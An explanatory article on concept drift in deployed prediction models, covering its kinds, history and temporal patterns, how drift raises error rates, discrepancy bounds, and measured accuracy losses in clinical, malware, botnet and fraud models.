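# Concept drift in deployed prediction models and its detection through falling accuracy

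## What concept drift is

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a prediction model is applied to. A deployed model keeps applying the pattern it learned from past records while the world that produced those records changes. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) lists spam filtering, creditworthiness, food sales and bus travel times among the prediction tasks affected by it.

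Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each case to one of a few categories. For example, a bank may want to predict which loan applicants will default. For each past loan, it has a record of what it knew on the day of the application, such as income, type of employment and existing debts, and of whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The facts known at the time of application are the input, X, and the true outcome is the label, Y. During training, a learning algorithm searches these records for a rule that predicts Y from X. During deployment, the bank uses that rule to predict Y for new applicants, for whom it knows only X.

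A prediction model relies on the assumption that future cases come from the same probability distribution as past ones. In *One or two things we know about concept drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) describe this as the distribution remaining constant during training, testing and application. For a model that predicts loan defaults, this means that each kind of applicant makes up a constant share of applications and defaults at a constant rate. Two applicants with identical files can still have different outcomes, so even a good model makes mistakes when the distribution is constant.

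### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular outcome. It is the product of two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how likely an applicant of a given kind is to default. In their survey, Gama and colleagues say that concept drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if the joint distribution of X and Y at t₀ differs from the one at t₁ for at least some X. Hinder and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time, which means that the date of a case carries some information about the case.

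An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish the kinds of drift. Suppose the bank sorts applicants only into salaried and self-employed. Of every 1,000 applicants, 800 are salaried, and 5% of them default. The other 200 are self-employed, and 20% of them default. Each group therefore has 40 defaults, and the overall default rate is 8%.

*Virtual drift*, also commonly called covariate shift, is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. For example, the bank advertises to freelancers, and the share of applicants who are self-employed, the riskier group, doubles to 40%. Each group is exactly as risky as before, so the relation in the old records still holds.

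*Real drift* is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but a downturn hits small businesses and 35% of the self-employed now default. An application from a self-employed person then carries a higher risk of default than an identical one did a year ago.

*Base-rate shift*, also called label shift or prior shift, is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each outcome. The joint distribution can also be factored as P(Y) P(X|Y), and in a pure base-rate shift P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Here P(X|Y) describes the borrowers in each outcome group. Half of defaulters are self-employed, compared with about 17% of repayers. If defaults rise from 8% to 11% of loans and the makeup of each group stays the same, the result is the last row of the table.

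| | Self-employed share of applicants | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Virtual drift | 40% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Real drift | 20% | 5% | 35% | 11% |
| Base-rate shift with fixed profiles | 21% | 7% | 26% | 11% |

The overall default rate ends at 11% in every case, so a bank that tracked only that rate could not tell which change was happening. The table also shows that the categories overlap. Virtual drift and real drift both changed the base rate here, and the base-rate shift changed P(Y|X) in both groups, so it is also real drift. The overlap is not specific to this example. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that the two factorizations describe the same joint distribution, so a change in any one of the four terms forces a change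 in at least one other.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes problems in which the inputs determine the outcome from problems in which the outcome produces the inputs. Its example of the first is card fraud, where the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud, and its example of the second is medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. The paper uses this distinction to separate two kinds of drift, reserving "covariate shift" for problems like fraud and "prior probability shift" for problems like diagnosis. The restriction makes sense because an epidemic can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms, while it is harder to think of an event that multiplies loan defaults without changing the profile of the defaulters.

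Researchers disagree about how often P(X) or P(Y|X) changes alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both were rarer than changes in only one, and considered them impossible to solve at the time. Bayram and colleagues write that in practice the two often change together. That seems likelier for the bank, since a downturn affects both who asks for a loan and who can pay it back.

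Anyone monitoring a model can detect a change in P(X) from the inputs alone, on the day they arrive. Detecting a change in P(Y|X), however, typically requires labels, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, and the bank gets its labels only when borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

### Where the term comes from

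The word "concept" comes from 1980s machine learning, where a standard task was concept attainment, which meant using labelled examples to find a description that separates the members of a category from everything else. Most work assumed that the category did not change. Schlimmer and Granger (1986) dropped that assumption in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. Their examples were a fox that has to revise its idea of prey when rabbits' coats turn brown in summer, and weather signs that stop predicting rain after a volcanic eruption. They tested their program, STAGGER, by switching the definition of a concept twice without signalling the change, from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Performance fell immediately after each switch and recovered as the program learned the new definition.

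The conference paper *Beyond incremental processing: Tracking concept drift* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) described a problem that every later method has had to face. A failed prediction may be noise, which a learner should tolerate, or it may be the first sign that the concept is changing, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

Ten years later, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) offered an explanation of why concepts change. A concept often depends on a *hidden context*, a circumstance that affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs. "Mild weather," for example, means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Another example came from a system that shifted work between computers in a cluster. The system had data only on queue lengths, but what counted as "overloaded" depended on the mix of jobs. The bank has the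 same problem if its application form records income and debts but not the state of the economy. In a recession, a variable that the model never had takes a new value, which appears as a change in P(Y|X).

In these early papers, "concept drift" means a change in the concept itself, which is now called real drift. Later papers use the term more broadly and less consistently. The survey by Gama and colleagues uses it in both senses. Its abstract ties the term primarily to a changing relation between input and target, while its formal definition covers any change in the joint distribution. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a longer version of the survey by Hinder and colleagues, records a convention in which "concept drift" means only real drift and virtual drift is called "data drift". To reduce the confusion, Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" for any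 change and "concept shift" for real drift, but other authors already used "concept shift" for abrupt drift. "Virtual drift" has also had several meanings. Gama and colleagues trace the original one to a 1993 paper by Widmer and Kubat, who meant an apparent change caused by incomplete data rather than by a change in the world.

The broad definition of concept drift, any change in P(X,Y), is more convenient for monitoring because people maintaining a deployed model rarely know at first which factor of the distribution has changed. They can specify the type of drift when the distinction matters.

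### How drift unfolds in time

Drift also varies in how long it takes. Cerqueira and colleagues describe each drift by the case at which it starts and the case at which it is complete. The number of cases between the two is the drift's width.

*Sudden* (or abrupt) drift has a width of zero, meaning that the change happens all at once. For example, a new bankruptcy law takes effect on a Monday, and borrowers default at a different rate from that day on. In their survey, Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently.

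*Incremental* drift passes through many intermediate states. If living costs rise a little each month, the same income supports a slightly smaller debt each month. In the plant, a sensor that slowly wears out causes this kind of drift.

In *gradual* drift, cases come from both an old and a new distribution for a while, and increasingly from the new one, with no intermediate concept between them. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader of property news who is losing interest in houses and turning to holiday homes, but who keeps going back to houses for some time.

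In *recurring* drift, an earlier distribution returns. This can happen irregularly, as with fashion, or on a schedule, as with the seasons. For example, a lender that sees a surge in small loans every December faces recurring drift.

Papers use the names of the two slow patterns, "gradual" and "incremental", in different ways, so it is safer to check an author's definition than to rely on the term. The definitions above match those in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), where gradual drift means that an old and a new data-generating model exist side by side. The 2024 article by Hinder and colleagues calls the mixture of two distributions "incremental", whereas the longer 2023 version calls it "gradual". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as gradual if no step within a given period exceeds a set size, and as incremental if each step leads further from the old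 concept and closer to the new one.

A single unusual case does not count as drift under any of these definitions. If one wealthy borrower defaults after a shipwreck, the default is an outlier, and the bank has no reason to change its model. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal that would make this explicit by requiring a new concept to last at least two time points, which is a very low bar but does exclude momentary disturbances.

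### Errors as a measurement

The *error rate* of a classifier is the share of its predictions that are wrong, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Each prediction incurs a loss of 0 if it matches the label and 1 if it does not, and the average loss over the joint distribution P(X,Y) is the probability of misclassification. A change in P(X,Y) changes the weights in this average, so it can change the error rate even if the model stays the same.

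As labels arrive, the losses form a sequence such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, called the *error stream*. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat each entry as a Bernoulli trial, which is like a toss of a possibly biased coin. The chance of a 1 is the true error rate, which can't be observed directly but can be estimated by the share of 1s so far. Because the error stream contains nothing about incomes, debts or how the model works, the same monitoring procedure can serve a loan model and a spam filter.

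*Test-then-train evaluation*, also known as prequential evaluation, can measure the accuracy of a model that keeps learning after deployment. The model first predicts the outcome of a new case. When the label arrives, the evaluator scores the prediction, and only then may the model learn from the case. Every score therefore comes from a case that the model had not yet learned from, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate test set. Cross-validation, the standard method for fixed collections of data, is unsuitable here because it divides the cases without regard to their dates and so mixes up the order in which drift would show. For a model that does not learn after deployment, the procedure is the same without the learning step.

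The evaluator still has to choose how far back to average. Suppose the bank's model was wrong on 8% of its first 10,000 loans and then on 20% of the next 500. The error rate over the whole history has risen only to 8.6%, while the rate over the latest 500 loans is 20%. Gama and colleagues therefore describe two alternatives to the full average: a sliding window that keeps only the most recent cases, and a fading factor that gives older cases less and less weight.

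A rising error rate was the natural first indicator of drift. Learning theory predicts that a learning model's error falls as examples accumulate, as long as the distribution stays the same, so a significant increase suggests that the distribution has changed. Users of a model also already cared about its error rate, and they could compute it using only predictions and labels.

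## How a change in the data raises the error rate

A model that nobody updates gives the same answer to the same input every day. If its error rate changes by more than chance, either the inputs have changed or their outcomes have. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x. The chance that this answer is wrong at time t is

r_t(x) = P_t(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x)

and the error rate is the average of that chance over all inputs:

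e(t) = Σ_x P_t(x) · r_t(x)

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Virtual drift changes the weights P_t(x), real drift changes the chances r_t(x), and base-rate shift usually changes both.

If the only input to the bank's model is whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed, the model makes the fewest errors by predicting that everyone will repay, because most borrowers in both groups do. It is then wrong about 5% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. Salaried applicants make up 80% of the total, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In the earlier table, virtual drift raises the self-employed share to 40%, which gives an error rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. Real drift leaves the shares unchanged but raises the self-employed default rate to 35%, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%.

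### Virtual drift

Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, its error rate is 4% + 6% = 10%. If the mix shifts to 50% easy and 50% hard, the error rate rises to 2.5% + 15% = 17.5%, even though P(Y|X) and the model's accuracy on each kind of case have not changed.

The size of the effect depends on the difference in error rate between hard and easy cases, which is 25 points here. Each ten-point rise in the share of hard cases adds 2.5 points to the overall error rate. Virtual drift can also make a model look better, because a ten-point fall in that share lowers the error rate by the same amount. If a model had the same error rate on easy and hard cases, a change in their shares would not affect its overall error rate.

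Cases can be hard to predict because their outcomes are uncertain, or because the training data contained too few of them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates the second problem with US census data. Its model predicted whether a person had a job, and the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, who are easier to predict because most are still in school. The model was 69% accurate on the general population, and giving more weight to the older people in the training data raised that to 80%. In a more extreme version, the training data contained nobody over 25, so reweighting was impossible. Accuracy was 66%, and new data from all ages raised it to 73%.

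Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, measured the effect more broadly. They took eleven benchmark datasets and shuffled the three real ones to remove any existing drift. They then created virtual drift by dividing the input space into regions and training and testing on different ones, and repeated this 1,000 times with eight types of model. Virtual drift alone lowered accuracy significantly in every combination of dataset and model except two, where the result was inconclusive. Because the divisions were artificial, the experiment shows that virtual drift can lower accuracy, but not how much it usually does so.

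When a model is too simple for the full problem, a change in the inputs can raise its error rate from 0 to 100%, even if P(Y|X) stays the same. An example in a proof by Hinder and colleagues has two inputs, and the outcome is positive when both have the same sign. If the first input is always negative during training, a linear model can be right every time by predicting "positive" when the second input is negative. If the first input is always positive after deployment, that rule is wrong every time.

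### Base-rate shift

For base-rate shift it is easier to group cases by outcome than by input. Call one outcome positive, such as default. The *miss rate* is the share of positives that the model labels negative, and the *false positive rate* is the share of negatives that it labels positive. If π is the share of positives among all cases, then

error rate = π · (miss rate) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate)

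A pure base-rate shift changes π but leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so a fixed model still misses the same share of defaulters and wrongly flags the same share of repayers.

Suppose the bank now has a better model, which misses 40% of defaulters and flags 5% of repayers. If 8% of borrowers default, its error rate is 3.2% + 4.6% = 7.8%. If 20% default, it is 8% + 4% = 12%. The miss rate is 35 points higher than the false positive rate, so each extra percentage point of defaults raises the error rate by 0.35 points.

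The effect reverses for a model that misses few positives but raises many false alarms, as a medical screening model might. If the model misses 5% of the sick and flags 20% of the healthy, its error rate falls from about 19.9% to 18.5% when an epidemic raises the share of sick people from 1% to 10%, even though it misses ten times as many patients.

If the two rates are equal, π has no effect. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a classifier that was right on 85% of positives and 85% of negatives, and cut the share of positives from 50% to 5%. Average accuracy over 200 runs was 84.9% before the change and 85.1% after it. (Other measures, such as precision, can still move a great deal.)

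P(X|Y) rarely stays fixed in real data, but π, the share of positives, can still affect accuracy. Prati and de Faria trained a decision tree on the first 20,000 records of an Australian electricity-market dataset and tested it, without updating it, on the remaining 25,312. Its accuracy correlated with π at 0.45. Accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives correlated with π at only 0.11 and 0.12, no more than two unrelated series of this kind could by chance. A correlation can't show how much of the change in accuracy came from π, but someone monitoring only accuracy on this stream would have been partly tracking changes in π.

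### Real drift and the error jump

The simplest case of real drift is a boundary that moves. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two independent inputs, x₀ and x₁, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At first the outcome is positive whenever x₀ + x₁ > 0. At some point the rule changes to x₀ + x₁ > b, where b > 0.

Suppose a model has learned the first rule perfectly and keeps applying it. It is still right when the sum is negative or above b, because both rules give the same outcome there, but it is wrong about every case in the strip between 0 and b. In the error-rate formula, r(x) rises from 0 to 1 inside the strip and stays at 0 elsewhere, so the new error rate is the share of inputs that fall in the strip.

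The sum of two independent standard normal numbers is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The sum is below b with probability Φ(b/√2) and below 0 with probability 0.5. The rise in the error rate before the model adapts, called the *error jump*, is therefore

Δe = Φ(b/√2) − 0.5

At b = 1 this is about 0.26, so a previously perfect model now gets roughly one case in four wrong. The jump is 0.42 at b = 2 and almost 0.50 at b = 4. It can't exceed 0.50 because the strip never holds more than half of the inputs. Moving the boundary from 0 to 1 adds 26 percentage points of error, while moving it from 1 to 2 adds only 16 more, because fewer inputs lie that far out. The jump therefore depends on P(X) as well as on the change in the rule, and moving the boundary through a region with no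 inputs causes no errors.

A moved boundary changes the miss rate or the false positive rate itself, while a pure base-rate shift leaves both unchanged. At b = 1, the old model still catches every positive, but it now flags about 34% of the negatives. Prati and de Faria found the same pattern on SEA, a standard synthetic benchmark. When they moved its threshold from 8 to 4, accuracy fell from 100% to 76%. The model still recognized every positive, but its accuracy on negatives dropped to 74%. The share of positives also fell, from 32% to 8%.

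How quickly the error rate rises depends on the pace of the drift. In a sudden drift, it rises by the full Δe at the next case. In a gradual drift, where old and new rules alternate, it rises in proportion to the share of cases that follow the new rule. If b is 4 and half the cases follow the new rule, the error rate is about 25%. In an incremental drift, the boundary moves from 0 to 4, and halfway, at b = 2, the error rate is already 42%.

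### Several changes at once

When both factors change, it is useful to know how much of the extra error came from each. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use an exact split. With 0 for the old period and 1 for the new one, it reads

e₁ − e₀ = Σ_x [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] · r₀(x) + Σ_x P₁(x) · [r₁(x) − r₀(x)]

The first sum is the part due to virtual drift, where the inputs change but the chance of error on each input stays the same. The second is the part due to real drift.

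If the mix of easy and hard cases in the earlier example goes from 80/20 to 50/50 while the model's error on hard cases rises from 30% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%. Under the split, 7.5 points of the increase come from the new mix and 5 points from the new relation.

Those shares depend on the order of the calculation. If the relation changes first, while only 20% of cases are hard, that change accounts for 2 points and the new mix for the other 10.5. Three points come from the additional hard cases being harder than before, so they belong to neither change alone. Prati and de Faria face the same ambiguity when they divide a change in accuracy between the base rate and the model's accuracy on each outcome, and they use the midpoint between the two orders. That is a reasonable convention, but an exact-looking breakdown of a fall in accuracy still deserves some suspicion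 when both parts are large.

A second difficulty is that the split requires r₀(x), the old chance of error, for every input that occurs in the new period. If the bank had never lent to students before this year, it has no old default rate for students. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two periods only on inputs that are reasonably common in both, and count the errors on unfamiliar inputs as part of the change in P(X).

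Singh and colleagues applied their method to differences between places, but the same algebra applies to differences between dates. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% in accuracy when they moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, and both kinds of shift harmed some subgroup of people. A model of hospital readmissions lost 6.1% between two hospitals. Part of the cause was that the hospitals extracted the number of emergency visits from their records in different ways, which can change a model's inputs even when patients' risks stay the same. After the researchers corrected this, their test no longer detected a subgroup with a significant loss from the change in inputs.

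### Errors that retraining can and cannot remove

Write p_t(x) for the probability of a positive outcome given x. The best answer a model can give is whichever outcome is more likely, and it is wrong with probability p_t(x) or 1 − p_t(x), whichever is smaller. Averaged over the inputs, this gives the lowest achievable error rate, or *irreducible error*:

e*(t) = Σ_x P_t(x) · min(p_t(x), 1 − p_t(x))

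The rest of a model's error rate, e(t) − e*(t), is the part that a better model could remove.

In the moved-boundary example, the irreducible error is zero before and after the change, so a model that learns the new rule returns to zero error. Minato and colleagues saw how quickly this can happen with an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that keeps learning from each new case. At b = 4 the error rate should jump by 50 percentage points, but the average over a window after the change rose by only about 2, because the forest had relearned the boundary within that window.

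Now suppose the boundary stays at 0 but 26% of outcomes begin to flip at random. The old model's error rate again rises from 0 to 26%, and the error stream looks much like the one from a boundary moved to b = 1. This time retraining does not help, because the old rule is still the best one available. This is real drift because P(Y|X) has changed, but the change is added noise, which raises the irreducible error to 26%. Hinder and colleagues use this kind of change in noise to show that a model's loss can change while the optimal model stays the same.

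Many changes add both errors that retraining can remove and errors that it can't. If the default rate of the self-employed rises from 20% to 35%, as in the earlier table, "will repay" is still the better prediction for them, so retraining on the same inputs removes none of the additional errors. If it rises to 60%, the old model's overall error rate goes from 8% to 16%. A retrained model would predict "will default" for the self-employed and be wrong for 40% of them, for an overall rate of 12%. Retraining therefore removes half of the increase.

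How much error is irreducible depends on the inputs the model receives. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Education was a hidden context in Widmer and Kubat's sense, and leaving it out made the difference between the states look like a change in P(Y|X). A new model that included education, trained only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate in Maryland. The bank might likewise do better to add a measure of the economy to its model's inputs than to refit the model on the same inputs every quarter.

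Comparing the old model with one trained on the new period separates the two parts. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, take the ratio of the two accuracies. In one of their tests, models classified students as male or female from American high school yearbook portraits taken between 1930 and 2013. Around 1970, accuracy was about 99% on photographs from the training period and 77% on those from later years. The old model kept about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so those newer models must have averaged around 86%. On these rounded figures, about 13 of the 22 lost points came from photographs that had become harder to classify, and 9 from the model's age.

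The comparison can overstate the irreducible error, because a model trained on one year's photographs may have too little data to match the best possible model. The method also requires labels from the new period, so it can explain a fall in accuracy but not predict one.

### The discrepancy bound

Learning theory offers a general limit on how much damage drift can do. For any model h in a class of models H,

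new error rate of h ≤ old error rate of h + discrepancy

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) defines the discrepancy as the largest change in expected loss between the old distribution and the new one for any model in the class H. Because the deployed model belongs to H, its error rate cannot change by more than the discrepancy, whatever the kind of drift.

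Sometimes the bound is exact. For example, if H contains all rules of the form x₀ + x₁ > c and the true boundary moves from 0 to 1, the deployed rule's error rate changes by 0.26, which is the largest change for any rule in H.

For the easy and hard cases, the bound is far above the actual error rate. Suppose H includes a model that is right about every easy case and wrong about every hard one. When the mix goes from 80/20 to 50/50, that model's error rate rises from 20% to 50%. The discrepancy is therefore 30 points, since a 30-point change in the mix cannot produce a larger one. This makes the bound for the deployed model 10% + 30% = 40%, while its actual error rate is 17.5%. The bound has to cover every model in H, including ones nobody would deploy. It would also add 30 points for a deployed model that was equally accurate on both kinds of case, although that model's error rate would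 not change.

Hinder and colleagues therefore describe such bounds as covering the worst possible outcome, which is unlikely in practice, and as very loose on average. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) describe a related family of bounds, which use only the inputs and allow for any true rule in the class, as usually vacuous in real settings and often infeasible to compute. For example, if some model in the class can perfectly tell old inputs from new ones, the bound permits an error rate of 100%. They explain that such bounds allow for a true rule chosen to make the deployed model fail, whereas the real rule existed before the model and does not change in response to it.

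Rosenfeld and Garg search for a plausible bad case instead of the worst one. They look for a simple second model, the critic, that agrees with the deployed model on old inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. They then assume that the truth is at least as favorable to the deployed model as the critic is. The resulting bound held in nearly all of their tests on image datasets, including some where accuracy had fallen by 70%. However, a poor search for the critic can underestimate the disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that this makes the bound look tighter while the true error may lie above it. The method also assumes that the same true rule holds in both periods. If the boundary moves while P(X) stays the same, no critic can disagree more on the new inputs than on the old ones, and the bound stays near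 the old error rate however much the real one has risen.

The original discrepancy bound is more useful for deciding how much old data to train on. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove a version of it for a model trained on a sequence of past cases. Some terms in this version shrink as the number of cases grows, and another is the average discrepancy between the past distributions and the next one. Including older cases reduces the terms that depend on the number of cases but tends to increase the average discrepancy. If the distribution drifts by at most a fixed amount per step, there is a best number of recent cases to keep, and faster drift makes that number smaller.

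## How much accuracy models lose after deployment

The discrepancy bound limits how much accuracy a model can lose, but measuring the actual loss requires scoring old models on newer data. A few researchers have tracked systems in daily use. Most instead run a back-test, in which they train a model on older records and score it on later ones, as if it had been deployed in between.

Many of these studies report the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC) rather than accuracy. A classifier usually computes a score for each case, such as a risk of default, and flags the cases that score above a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. If the bank's model has an AUC of 0.8, a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a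 randomly chosen repayer about 80% of the time.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, so it does not depend on the classification threshold or on how many positives and negatives there are. A pure base-rate shift therefore leaves it unchanged. The error rate can rise while the AUC stays the same, and a fall in AUC cannot be converted into a rise in the error rate.

### Clinical systems in daily use

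Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time, but the AUC fell in all four.

| System | AUC before deployment | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Calibration slope before, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
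| A: patients getting worse on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The *calibration slope* measures whether the predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be, rather than whether they are in the right order. It is 1 when the spread is right, and below 1 when high risks are too high and low risks too low. In systems A and B, the slope had clearly dropped within six months, while the AUC had barely moved. Hospital staff who act on every risk above a fixed threshold would already have been acting on too many or too few patients. In system D, by contrast, the AUC fell early while the slope remained statistically compatible with 1.

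These losses are modest, and the one for system C is small enough to be due to chance. But the decline was gradual and the "later" column averages everything after the sixth month, so performance at the end was probably lower than the table shows. Kopanitsa also left out systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, including any whose problems the hospital had noticed and fixed.

The calibration slope tended to fall when more of a model's inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing at the time of prediction. It had almost no association with changes in patients' demographics. Each system had roughly twenty monthly observations, so this is weak evidence of cause, but it suggests that changes in how a hospital records patient data can affect calibration more than changes in the patients do.

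### A change of diagnosis codes

One such change occurred in October 2015, when Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000. The switch changed the inputs of every model that used the codes, even though patients' illnesses were the same.

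*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) used 239,246 admissions to this hospital to measure the effect on predictions of death in hospital. The study trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model (both combine many decision trees) on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on all twelve years. On almost every measure, models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the code change. The models' age did not cause this difference, because models trained on ICD-10 records also did worse on the older ICD-9 records. Base-rate shift did not cause it either, because the share of patients who died stayed at about 3%.

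The break appeared even though the study had first grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. To protect patients' privacy, the dataset gives only a three-year period for each admission. The assigned year can therefore be off by one, which is why the break appears around 2014 instead of 2015. Repeating the analysis with the three-year periods did not change the conclusions.

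In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) measured the loss for a different task at the same hospital, predicting sepsis. They wanted to know how commercial sepsis predictors age, but the companies Epic and Dascena do not publish their models, so the researchers built replicas from the known lists of inputs. Epic's list has more than 40 items, including diagnoses, while Dascena's consists of age and six vital signs. For each list, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a patient's hourly measurements in order. They trained all the models on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, and the table gives the models' AUC on unseen patients.

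| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic list, RNN | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic list without ICD codes, RNN | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list without ICD codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena list, RNN | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
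| Dascena list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By the last period, the RNN with Epic's inputs did barely better than random scores. Its training data contained only ICD-9 codes, so it could not use the ICD-10 codes that replaced them. The same kind of network trained without any codes still had an AUC of 0.671 in that period, so leaving them out avoided about 70% of the drop in AUC. When the researchers ignored dates and split all patients at random, the codes added almost nothing, raising the RNN's AUC from 0.783 to 0.787.

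The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else had changed too. Over the decade, staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Because the standard definition of sepsis depends partly on when clinicians order such samples, the change in hospital routine had changed the labels. The replicas can't show how the commercial products performed, especially if hospitals retrained those products.

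### Drift caused by opponents

Malware authors, unlike anyone at the hospital, are trying to defeat the model. According to *Trident* (2026), they adapt to each new defense and often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. This lets them keep changing a program until the detector misses it. Rosenfeld and Garg's bounds assume that the truth does not change in response to the model, which is doubtful for malware.

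In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how malware detection worsens over time, using about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest. Of the detectors they trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, a gradient boosting model called LightGBM did best on held-out apps from those years, where it missed 1.7% of malware. It missed 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025. The share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

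This pattern is to be expected when malware developers are trying to evade the detector and developers of harmless apps have no reason to. It also makes the overall loss of accuracy depend heavily on how common malware is. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, and at that ratio the miss and false positive rates imply that the error rate rises from about 2% to 33%. If only one app in ten were malware, the same rates would imply a rise from 2.6% to 7.6%.

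The decline was uneven. Haque and colleagues tracked the *F1 score*, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of flagged apps that are malware. The score fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. On a second dataset, the F1 score of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 fell from 86% in 2013 to 67% in 2014, then held steady, averaging 68% over the next four years.

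Detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, also lose accuracy over time. Botnet software generates large numbers of web addresses to stay in contact with its operators, and attackers change the generators to get past filters. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained three existing detectors on single years of data from 2017 onward and tested them on every later year up to 2025. The share of botnet addresses the detectors missed rose sharply with the age of the training data. Models trained on 2023 data started out well but degraded within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Harmless addresses drifted too, since about a third of a list of the million most popular sites changes within a year, and the detectors flagged more of them by mistake.

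A model with a different design stayed much more accurate. Lee and colleagues first trained it on general tasks, such as filling in masked characters in an address, and then on detection, using only data from 2017–2019. Its F1 score over 2020–2025 was 96%, although 83 families of generators appeared only in the test years.

Accuracy losses are harder to interpret in fraud studies because the share of transactions that are fraudulent usually changes over the same period. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), the AUC of a random forest fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 in a later period. Its average precision, a measure of how many of the flagged transactions are illicit, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions were rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision even for an equally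 good model. But a change in how common they are can't by itself lower AUC, so the model also got worse at ranking illicit transactions above legitimate ones.

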